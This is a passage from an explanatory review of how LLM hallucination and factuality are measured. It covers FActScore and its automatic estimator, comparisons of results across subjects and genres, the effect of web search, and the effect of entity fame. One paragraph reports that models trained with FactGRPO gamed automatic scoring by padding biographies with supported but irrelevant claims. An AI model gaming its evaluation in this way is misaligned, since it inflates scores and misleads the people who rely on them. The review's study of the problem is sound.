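| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

The scores match the labels only if the denominator includes irrelevant facts. PerplexityAI therefore lost more points to irrelevance than to unsupported claims, often because it copied search results that had little to do with the question. In one of the paper's examples, a request about John Estes produced a description of William Estes, an actor. Without the irrelevant facts, the three scores would be about 49%, 65% and 85%. Both ways of scoring are defensible, but a score of 71.5% does not mean that 28.5% of PerplexityAI's statements were false.

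Some of the Not-supported labels weren't clear errors. Min and colleagues examined 30 of them from PerplexityAI. In 13 cases a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For instance, PerplexityAI called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when Wikipedia had him as Pitcher of the Week. Another seven claims, such as a role in a well-known film, should have been on the page if they were true. The remaining ten were more doubtful. Five were subjective, often because PerplexityAI had copied a journalist's praise as though it were fact. Three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one repeated an error in Wikipedia. If a third of all PerplexityAI's Not-supported labels were like these ten, about 4% of its facts would be affected. The result can't be applied to InstructGPT or ChatGPT, which did not copy from search results.

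Min and colleagues found that precision fell later in the response for all three systems, as well as for less famous people. They suggest that biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which are common in training text, and that early mistakes lead to later ones. Long answers are worth testing for this reason, since a short question would test only the easy facts that come first. But a model can also raise its score by stopping early. FActScore does not penalize short answers or refusals, and Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside it.

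### The automatic estimator

Hand labelling is slow, so Min and colleagues automated it. InstructGPT splits the response into facts, and a search program finds five passages on the person's Wikipedia page for each fact. A language model uses these passages to label the fact true or false. One variant adds a second check, which hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates how well it can be predicted from the reference text. That variant counts a fact as true only if it passes both checks.

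The paper's main claim, that the estimated score differs from the human one by less than 2 percentage points, holds only if one picks the best variant for each system after seeing the human labels. A small LLaMA model with both checks was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT as the judge, with retrieval alone, was off by 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 and 6.8 for the other two. Nobody knows in advance which variant suits a new model, and the paper recommends running both.

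An accurate estimate of the percentage of facts that are supported doesn't mean that the individual labels are right, because opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 facts are supported. A judge that accepts ten unsupported facts and rejects ten supported ones gets 20 labels wrong, but its estimate is exactly 60%. A second judge that accepts the same ten unsupported facts and makes no other mistakes gets only ten labels wrong, but its estimate is 70%.

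Much the same happened with the real judges. Min and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each one found unsupported facts. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that are unsupported with the share of unsupported facts that the judge flags, and 100 is perfect. On ChatGPT's biographies, the LLaMA variant came within half a point of the true total but had an F1 of only 70.5. ChatGPT as judge reached 80.2, but its total was much worse because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting facts that Wikipedia did not support. On PerplexityAI's biographies, the LLaMA variant scored 53.3 and ChatGPT scored 65.8. The estimator is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding which sentence to delete or supplying the labels for testing a hallucination detector.

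The estimator works well for ranking models. Min and colleagues ran it on 6,500 biographies of 500 other people, written by twelve models and by humans, and the scores from the two best variants were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt the estimator with freely available models and rescored ten of the original twelve. The new scores had a correlation above 0.99 with those from both original variants, even though GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1% on the new version and 73.1% and 59.9% on the originals.

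Models that rank close together on precision can still differ greatly in other ways. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in the 2023 comparison, but most users would call GPT-4 the better biographer because it wrote 61 facts per biography to ChatGPT's 37 and declined to answer less often.

### Biographies in current research

Min and colleagues wrote that "all of our experiments focus on people biographies and Wikipedia", and they did not present the test as a general measure of truthfulness. Their only trial outside biographies used ten requests for summaries of language-processing papers. The automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%. They called for larger studies.

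Researchers kept using biographies partly because they had few alternatives. *Embedding Trust* (2025) notes that datasets for open-ended long answers are much scarcer than multiple-choice ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes the 183 biography prompts as one of six test sets. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives models the same request for about 9,000 people and adds other material, such as plot summaries. Biographies also became popular independently of FActScore. For example, *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) checks Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists against facts that a different group collected in 2023.

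Some papers keep FActScore's name or scoring method but change the test. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the name but tells the model to leave out anything it is unsure of and to put one fact in each sentence. Those instructions should raise precision and make the response easier to split, so the results aren't comparable with those from the plain 2023 prompt. *It's All Training* (2026) keeps the scoring method but, instead of requesting biographies, asks the model about subjects drawn from 52,183 Wikipedia articles. It also separates claims that the article contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts.

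*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) still cites ChatGPT's old score of 58%. It describes the other 42% of claims as unsupported, although nearly a quarter of those were irrelevant. It also says that retrieval raised the score to 66%, but PerplexityAI, which uses retrieval, scored 71.5%.

Some studies test only biographies. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to meet the level of accuracy a user requests. They had it write biographies of 500 people, removed the facts it was least confident about until each text reached the target accuracy, and trained the model on the results. On 183 other people, 23.6% of its biographies were fully supported when the prompt demanded complete accuracy, compared with none before training. The first limitation they list is that they tested only biographies, scored with FActScore. A model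 could learn which biographical details are risky, such as exact dates and minor awards, without learning when to be cautious in medicine or law.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with FLAME, a method meant to improve factuality without making answers less helpful. They reproduced its biography result but not the broader claim. The biography score was 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. But in a general test of helpfulness, the model won only 37.7% of comparisons with a model trained in the ordinary way, against a published 51.2%. Changes to the pipeline, including a different judge, may explain part of the gap.

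Amatya and colleagues also found that models can exploit automatic scoring. Human annotators in 2023 counted irrelevant facts against a model, but automatic versions often give credit for any statement that the evidence supports. The training method FactGRPO rewarded models this way, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the request. Across all methods that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points.

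### Whether biographies still separate models

AI companies now usually publish the error rate on FActScore's prompts. The fullest recent comparison is OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), which covers models without web search. It also includes results for LongFact, a set of questions written by a language model. Some of these questions ask for detailed answers about specific people, places and other objects.

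| Model | Error rate, FActScore prompts | Error rate, LongFact objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.9% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 23.5% | 6.8% |
| o4-mini | 38.7% | 8.9% |

The biography prompts separated these models better than LongFact did, and o3, a strong reasoning model, scored far below GPT-4.1 on them. A biography of an obscure person tests whether a model knows many minor details and whether it stops when it runs out of them, and reasoning ability may not help much with either.

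Progress since 2023 has surely been large, but part of the 39-point gap between ChatGPT's 58% precision and GPT-5's 97% comes from new scoring rules. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took only the prompts from FActScore. Its o3 model lists the claims relevant to the request, then checks them on the web in batches of ten. Irrelevant statements are therefore not scored, and a true claim can pass even if Wikipedia omits it.

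The gap between models narrows with web search. OpenAI reports an error rate of 1.0% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 5.7% for o3. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) also used FActScore, which it describes as 500 biography questions, and tested its models with search tools. VentureBeat put the new model's error rate at 2.97%, down from 9.89%, and called the test "a factual QA benchmark", a description that omits that the questions were about biographies.

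Differences between the best models are now too small to interpret with confidence. For GPT-5's reasoning version without search, OpenAI reports 3.7% in the system card and 2.8% on the developer page. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini in the table. The grader also adds uncertainty. When OpenAI checked a similar automatic grader on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it agreed with people on 75% of claims, although OpenAI judged that the grader was right more often than people were. Published biography scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra uses flagged conversations instead.

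Biographies of obscure people may still reveal differences between models. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked models for a biography of its author, a software researcher who is not widely known and who checked every claim from personal knowledge. Of the 33 models listed, 13 made no mistakes, while Grok 4 made nine and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made at least ten. Gemini 3 Pro, a recent model at the time, made four, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash made none. The test covers one person and uses one response per model, so the ranking means little. Counting errors also favours short responses. The shortest, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, and the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times its length.

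## Do results on biographies hold in other subject areas?

Suppose a paper reports that model A makes fewer mistakes than model B in biographies, and that giving B a search engine halves its error rate. A company that wants to use B for tax questions might hope that the error rate, the ranking and the benefit of search all carry over, but any one of them could fail to even if the others do. For example, both models might make more mistakes on tax questions while A remains more accurate than B, or search might reduce errors in biographies but not in answers about tax law.

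The most direct test is *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), which kept FActScore's scoring method but replaced its list of people with names that users had mentioned in a million real chatbot conversations.

### People compared with places, software and companies

GPT-3.5 picked out the proper names in the conversations, and GPT-4o checked them and removed any with more than one meaning. For each remaining name, Zhao and colleagues collected up to ten web pages through Google as the reference source. The final set had 7,917 entities, such as Nigeria, the Vietnam War and the programming tool GraphQL. About half of the entities have no Wikipedia page. Each of fifteen models then wrote a paragraph about every entity.

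The table shows the percentage of atomic facts the web pages supported, for the five subjects with more than 500 entities. These percentages exclude abstentions, as in FActScore, so the second column gives the share of all entities each model wrote about.

| Model | Answered | People | Culture | Geography | Computing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
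| GPT-4o | 95.5 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84.2 | 90.9 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.9 | 80.1 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 91.8 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.1 | 81.5 | 88.7 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.0 | 78.2 | 86.6 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 88.4 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 95.3 | 75.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
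| Command R+ | 97.2 | 78.1 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 84.9 |
| Command R | 99.6 | 76.8 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 84.5 |
| Sonar-Large | 97.7 | 78.4 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Sonar-Small | 97.9 | 77.5 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 96.7 | 71.6 | 85.9 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 67.1 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.1 | 58.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 81.6 |

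People were the worst subject for 13 of the 15 models, so a biography test would make most of them look less accurate than they were on other subjects. The size of the gap varies widely between models. Mistral-7B's rate of unsupported facts was about three times as high for people as for computing (41% against 14%), GPT-4o's was about twice as high, and Claude 3 Haiku's was slightly lower for people. No single factor would therefore convert a biography error rate into one for computing. Scores on people also range more widely, from 58.9 to 94.4, compared with 85.1 to 93.9 on computing.

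Some of the gap between subjects may come from the scoring. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the facts marked as unsupported for 50 entities and three models, and found that a fifth to a quarter were not mistakes. The share was similar for all three models, so the comparison between models is probably fair. They did not check whether it was similar for people and software. If the web pages they collected cover people less thoroughly than software, the scores for people are too low.

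The ranking of models carries over from people to computing better than the error rate does. The rank correlation between the two subjects is 0.79, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, and 22 of the 105 pairs of models swap places. Sonar-Large beats Mixtral-8x22B by 2.8 points on people but loses to it by 3.4 on computing, so someone who used the biography results to choose between them for a programming assistant would pick the wrong one.

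Chance probably doesn't explain the swaps, even though the computing scores are so close together. The geography and finance scores are just as close, yet the rankings for all three subjects agree almost perfectly with one another (0.93 to 0.98). Each agrees less well with the ranking for people (0.79 to 0.84). People therefore seem to be the exception among these subjects, and a test built on software or companies would have predicted the other results better than biographies did.

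### How abstention distorts the comparison

The order of the two best models in the table depends on the subject. Claude 3 Haiku leads GPT-4o by 6.2 points on people but trails it by 0.7 on culture, 1.2 on geography and 0.3 on computing. Its lead on people is large enough to put it first overall.

Haiku also declined to write about more than a quarter of the entities, far more than any other model. If it declined mostly when the subject was obscure, it was scored on an easier set of entities. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the top five models on 5,891 entities that, by their count, all five had written about. (Haiku's response rate implies slightly fewer, about 5,750.) GPT-4o took the lead on this set, with its score rising from 92.3 to 95.1 while Haiku's rose only from 93.4 to 93.7.

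A second comparison used a stricter score, which gives a model one point for a response with no unsupported facts and zero for an abstention. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 scored clearly higher than the other models. The results were not broken down by subject, so they don't show whether Haiku would still lead on people, though much of its lead would probably disappear.

### When the kind of writing changes too

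WildHallucinations covers subjects other than biography, but its prompts are all requests for a paragraph describing a named thing. Users also ask models to explain why the sky is blue or to help with an essay, and the answers mix facts with advice, comparisons and examples. FActScore's method splits all of this into "facts" to check. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) argues that this penalises a model for sentences that nobody could check, such as one comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape.

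VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. A language model reads each sentence alongside its neighbours so that it can replace "he" with a name. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a second model decides whether up to ten search results support every part of the claim.

Unlike FActScore, VeriScore also takes account of how much the model wrote. For a response with a list of claims C, of which S are supported,

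P = S / |C|  R = min(S / K, 1)  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

and the score is 0 if no claim is supported. K is the median number of claims that all the tested models' responses contain for that kind of prompt, which was 26 for biographies. A model that makes 20 claims and gets 15 right has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 15/26 and a score of 0.65. One that makes 40 claims and gets 26 right is less precise, at 0.65, but scores 0.79. VeriScore results therefore can't be compared directly with FActScore results, even on the same biographies.

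Song and colleagues first counted how many verifiable claims GPT-4 makes per sentence, then scored 16 models on 50 prompts of each factual kind. The last column below, calculated from their published scores, gives Kendall's tau, a measure of how well each ranking of the models agrees with the one for biographies. Tau is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, adjusted for ties.

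| Prompts | Verifiable claims per sentence | Agreement with biographies (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a passage from a recent non-fiction book | 2.31 | 0.57 |
| LongFact questions | 2.24 | 0.65 |
| Biographies | 2.08 | |
| AskHistorians (a history forum) | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| ELI5 (a forum for simple explanations) | 1.71 | 0.69 |
| ShareGPT (ordinary ChatGPT requests) | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Creative writing | 0.03 | |

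On the same measure, the rankings for people and computing in WildHallucinations have a tau of 0.58. So changing both genre and subject does not seem to alter the ranking much more than changing the subject alone, except for ordinary ChatGPT requests.

The correlations between tasks are all positive and statistically significant, so the abstract overstates the result when it says that a model's score on one task "does not necessarily correlate" with its score on another. The correlation is weakest between ShareGPT and biographies and between ShareGPT and AskHistorians (tau = 0.39 for both), and strongest between ELI5 and AskHistorians (0.82). A tau of 0.39 still means that about 30% of model pairs rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model, ranked first of all 16 on ShareGPT with 54.8, ahead of GPT-4o's 51.5, but scored 30.0 on biographies to GPT-4o's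 56.7.

Part of that disagreement must be chance, because most models scored between 41 and 55 on ShareGPT, and 50 prompts can't reliably rank models that close. But it is still a concern that biographies predict results on ShareGPT least well, because that set most resembles ordinary use.

Error levels changed far more than rankings did. GPT-4o scored 86.7 on LongFact and 56.7 on biographies, while the weakest model, Gemma-2B, scored 60.7 and 4.6.

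Scores are also harder to interpret outside biographies. When people checked 320 of the extracted claims against search results, they found that the results supported 55% and contradicted less than 3%. The rest were inconclusive, and VeriScore counts those as unsupported. Claims from GPT-4's ELI5 answers average 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographical facts, and they often assert a connection that no web page states explicitly. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era, so the claim counted as unsupported, whether or not it was true. A low score on history questions may therefore mean that a model is making things up or just that its claims are hard to look up.

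### Law, medicine and code

Professional fields matter more to most users than trivia does, and the best recent evidence on them comes from *HalluHard* (February 2026). Fan, Delsad and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model then played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Except in programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and the grader opened those sources, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not support the claim.

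To limit costs, the researchers scored up to 1,500 claims per model in each of law, research and medicine. In programming, they scored 600 whole responses, looking for invented software packages, functions or settings. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages, so lower is better.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
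| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

These rates are much higher than the 2.8% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5 on biographies, but they measure something different. Without a search engine, a model has to remember which document contains a fact, and a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. So an 85.6% rate in medicine does not mean that 85.6% of what Opus says about medicine is false. The rates also don't show that models know law better than medicine, because many of the legal questions ask how a well-known rule applies, such as whether a witness's testimony is admissible, while the medical ones come from particular guideline documents.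 The programming column counts whole responses, so it can't be compared with the others.

Rankings are safer to compare, and they show much the same pattern as in WildHallucinations. Across the 15 configurations without web search, the rank correlation is 0.88 between law and medicine and 0.72 between medicine and programming. GPT-5.2-thinking leads in law by 11 points, but Opus leads in programming. DeepSeek-Reasoner ranks seventh of 15 in medicine and last in programming. Fan and colleagues checked their grader against people only on research questions, where the two agreed on 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, so the grader's accuracy on court opinions is unknown.

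However, they also ran an experiment with 350 short questions about artworks, research papers, geography, history and science, nearly all about obscure or invented things, and found no clear dependence on subject. Whether the thing existed mattered much more, because models often admitted ignorance about invented papers and artworks but guessed about real, little-known ones. This suggests that results differ between subjects partly because the questions differ in how obscure they are. With only 50 questions in each category, though, the experiment could easily have missed the moderate differences that larger tests find.

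### Whether a remedy carries over

Web search is the usual remedy for hallucination, and its benefit varies more by field than error rates or rankings do. In HalluHard, it cut Opus's hallucination rate from 84.0% to 29.6% in research and from 85.6% to 29.2% in medicine. The rate fell by only 12 points in law and rose slightly in programming. GPT-5.2-thinking improved in every field except law, where its rate rose by 2 points. Chance could explain those two small rises, but not their contrast with drops of more than 50 points.

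Search also changes which model is best. In programming, Opus leads GPT-5.2-thinking by 6.5 points when neither can search, but trails it by 13 when both can. In research, Opus goes from 9 points behind without search to 23 ahead with it. Fan and colleagues noticed that Claude cites encyclopedias more often, while GPT more often cites research papers, many of them PDFs that the models can't open from a search link. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking cites a nonexistent or wrong paper for only 6.4% of research claims, but in 51.6% of cases the source does not support the claim.

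The older data from WildHallucinations show a similar pattern. Perplexity's Sonar-Small, which searches the web, appears from its full name and size to be a version of Llama-3-8B. It beats that model by 10.4 points on people and 7.4 on culture, but by only 0.7 on computing, and it is half a point worse on geography. Someone who tested it only on biographies would have reported a large benefit from search, which would have been wrong for half the other subjects. Perplexity may have made other changes besides adding search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. Zhao and colleagues isolated it better by turning search off in four models, but they report the results only for all subjects together. Three of the four did worse without search, and Sonar-Large did better.

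Extra reasoning also helps more in some subjects than others. Letting GPT-5.2 think before answering lowered its hallucination rate on HalluHard by 13 points in law and 4 in research, but had no effect in medicine. The effect of a longer conversation also depends on the task. In tasks with citations, hallucinations became more common from the first answer to the third, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer reappeared later. In programming, hallucinations became less common, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions narrowing from building a program to fixing one function.

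### Whether one model leads everywhere

The broadest comparison by subject is the factual-recall test AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short questions in business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without tools. If c answers are correct, i incorrect and p partly correct, and the model abstains a times, its net score is

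100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

so a wrong answer cancels out a right one and an abstention costs nothing.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall score, 4.8, and also led in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. With roughly 1,000 questions per subject, a score near zero has a margin of error of about 5 points, so some of these leads may be due to chance. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favour OpenAI's models.

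All of those models are now out of date. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, even though the company removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so which model is most truthful still depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis shows its subject scores as colours, scaled separately for each subject, so a subject in which models differ by 2 points can look as varied as one in which they differ by 30.

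None of these tests shows which subjects are hardest for models, because the people who build them choose the difficulty. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard enough. *FactBench* (2024) selects real user prompts by estimating how often strong models answer them with incorrect or uncheckable statements. If models score lower on health than on law in a test like this, the reason may simply be that the filter selected harder questions for health than for law.

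Changing the task can change how models rank more than changing the subject does. Google's FACTS suite (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*) tests 15 models on recalling facts from memory, answering with a search tool, staying faithful to a supplied document and describing images. Models' ranks on recall correlate only weakly with their ranks on faithfulness (0.28) and search (0.23). OpenAI's o3 beats Claude 4.5 Opus on recall (57.1% against 30.6%) but loses by almost as much on faithfulness (36.2% against 62.1%). Their headline scores, which average all four tests, are within a point of each other.

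## How does the fame of the entities asked about change the result?

A test of law or medicine can look harder than a test of geography only because it asks about more obscure things. Researchers have studied this effect directly since 2022, usually in terms of entity popularity, or how well known a person, place or thing is.

A model learns facts from text that mentions them, so it learns a fact that appears in three documents less reliably than one that appears in thirty thousand. When it doesn't know a fact, it can still produce a plausible guess instead of declining to answer, because it has learned what biographies usually contain and which names are common in which countries. If it has seen a name only a few times, it also has little basis for telling a guess from a memory. For example, when Min and colleagues used language models to check facts, several versions of their checker accepted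 the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

### The founding studies

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured popularity by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

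People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, which is good evidence that the documents caused the right answers. On questions with few matching documents, the model did badly both times.

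Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly views of an entity's Wikipedia page, and built PopQA to cover entities with a wide range of page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA's questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities, which implies about 41% on the rest. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, it scored only 4 points higher than a model with 6 billion parameters, because extra size mostly helped with well-known entities. The correlation between page views (on a logarithmic scale) and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Popularity mattered little for some kinds of question, such as which country something is in, because models can often guess the answer from the name.

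The two teams disagreed about the value of larger models. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with model size, but so slowly that BLOOM would need over a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy.

Both papers also give a reason to distrust the most popular datasets. Mallen and colleagues report that famous entities dominate Natural Questions, and Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents. Testing a method on both datasets therefore still tests it mostly on fairly well-known facts.

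### One model, two scores

FActScore shows the largest popularity effect of these early studies. Across its five levels of fame, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the least famous. Each level had only about 37 people, so both figures are rough. Some of the fall also comes from true claims that Wikipedia omits. Correcting for these with Min and colleagues' small web check would raise the 16% to about 24%, or to 39% at the top of the margin of error. Either way, a gap of at least 40 points would remain.

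If a share p of the people in a test are famous and the rest are very obscure, ChatGPT's expected score is

80p + 16(1 − p) = 16 + 64p

The same model, with the same prompt and scoring rule, scores 67.2% on a test where 80% of the people are famous and 28.8% on one where 20% are.

The mix of famous and obscure people can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model scores 70% on famous people and 30% on obscure ones. It scores lower than the first model on the first test (62% to 67.2%) and higher on the second (38% to 28.8%). The two models tie when about 58% of the people are famous. A single average can therefore show which model is better for a particular use only if the test has roughly the same mix of famous and obscure subjects as that use.

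### Whether users ask about famous or obscure things

The right mix of famous and obscure entities for testing a general-purpose chatbot is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues took the entities in WildHallucinations from real conversations, and 52% of them have no Wikipedia page. None of these could appear in FActScore, which sampled only people with Wikipedia pages. The true share without a page may be higher, because Zhao and colleagues dropped entities for which they could find no usable web page.

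However, the 52% is a share of distinct entities, not of requests. If a thousand users ask about Nigeria and one asks about a small software tool, both subjects count once. Wikipedia page views suggest that attention is very uneven. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, found that 81 rivers, 0.2% of those with an English Wikipedia page, received a third of all views of river pages in 2024. It seems likely that most of the names chatbot users mention are obscure while a large share of their requests concern a few famous ones, though they may be less drawn to famous subjects than Wikipedia readers are.

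Models make more errors on the obscure half of the entities. On Zhao and colleagues' stricter, all-or-nothing score, all eight models they compared did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most. That score counts refusals as failures, so refusals may explain part of the drop for cautious models. The two GPT models rarely refused, so most of their drop probably comes from errors.

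### Does search remove the effect?

Early studies of short questions suggested that a search tool largely solves the problem. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs with each question, accuracy on rare facts was no longer low. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieving one passage per question raised GPT-3's accuracy on PopQA by 7 points. Most of the benefit was on obscure entities, while retrieval helped little on famous ones and sometimes lowered accuracy. It corrected 17% of answers across the whole dataset and made 10% wrong, the latter usually because the passage did not contain the answer.

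In biographies, by contrast, PerplexityAI's precision was half as high for the least famous people as for the most famous, even though it could search the web. When precision was measured by whole sentences, the relative drop was 64%.

The format of the task probably explains much of the difference. A short question needs one fact, and the researchers built their questions from facts in Wikipedia or Wikidata. A biography needs dozens of facts, and for an obscure person there may not be that many to find. When Braslavski and colleagues collected rare rivers, disasters and cars, many of the Wikipedia pages had only one or two sentences. A system that writes a full-length answer from so little has to invent something or add irrelevant material. PerplexityAI often added irrelevant material.

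Even when search finds the right page, the model may not follow it. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims from Command R and Command R+, both using web search. In 44% of cases the model had the correct text but departed from it, while the search had returned irrelevant text in only 4%. Another 18% came from websites that contradicted one another. The claims concerned entities of all kinds, so these shares may differ for rare ones. By one measure of rarity, models with search held up better on rare entities than models without it, but they still did worse on entities that lack a Wikipedia page.

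Newer systems that search repeatedly seem to fail differently, more by leaving facts out than by getting them wrong. In *PolitNuggets*, Zhu (2026) had search agents reconstruct the careers of 400 politicians and scored them on facts missing from Wikipedia. For American politicians, about 91% of the events that Google's Gemini Deep Research listed were correct, but it found only 68% of the verified events. For politicians from other countries, the figures were 89% and 58%. Zhu compiled the verified events from what the agents had found, so true coverage may be lower. FActScore doesn't count omissions, so it would not detect most of this problem.

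### Measures of popularity

Researchers cannot observe fame directly, so every study uses a proxy. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) uses the number of results that Google reports. Its dataset, PHD, has 100 entities with fewer than 100,000 results, 100 with between 100,000 and a million, and 100 with more than a million. ChatGPT wrote a brief encyclopedia article on each entity, and people marked an article as non-factual if it contained even a minor error. They marked 40% of the articles as non-factual in the group with the fewest results, 24% in the middle group and 14% in the group with the most. The difference between 24% and 14% could be due to chance, but the difference between 40% and 14% could not.

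Accuracy depends much less on fame in PHD than in FActScore. For the least famous people in FActScore, 84% of ChatGPT's individual facts failed, whereas for the least-searched entities in PHD, 60% of whole articles had no errors. The PHD articles were short and were not only about people, which would make them easier. The two benchmarks also define rarity differently. An entity with 90,000 search results counts as "low" in PHD but may be far better known than someone whose page gets fewer than 100 views, so a result for "rare" entities is hard to interpret without knowing the measure and cut-off.

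| Measure | Who uses it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention both question and answer | Kandpal and colleagues | Requires the training text, and about 40% of the matching documents are irrelevant |
| Wikipedia page views | Mallen and colleagues, Braslavski and colleagues | Changes over time and between languages |
| The larger of page views and mentions in a body of text | Min and colleagues | Keeps any overestimate in either number |
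| Google results | Yang and colleagues | Includes pages about others with the same name |
| Perplexity, or how surprising a language model finds the name | Zhao and colleagues | Gives low rarity to an obscure firm with an ordinary name |

Measures of fame disagree most when interest is local. Braslavski and colleagues compared views of English and Chinese Wikipedia pages and found correlations of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake that counts as obscure in an English test may be well known to Chinese readers, and a model trained on a lot of Chinese text may answer questions about it well. Min and colleagues took the larger of two numbers because either one could make a well-known person look obscure, for example when a name did not match the title of the Wikipedia page.

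Some facts about famous entities are obscure. Kandpal and colleagues found that how often a question's entity was mentioned predicted accuracy fairly well overall. But the relationship disappeared among facts whose question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Using page views to estimate difficulty has the same weakness, because questions about Napoleon's birthplace and his dentist's name would be rated equally easy.

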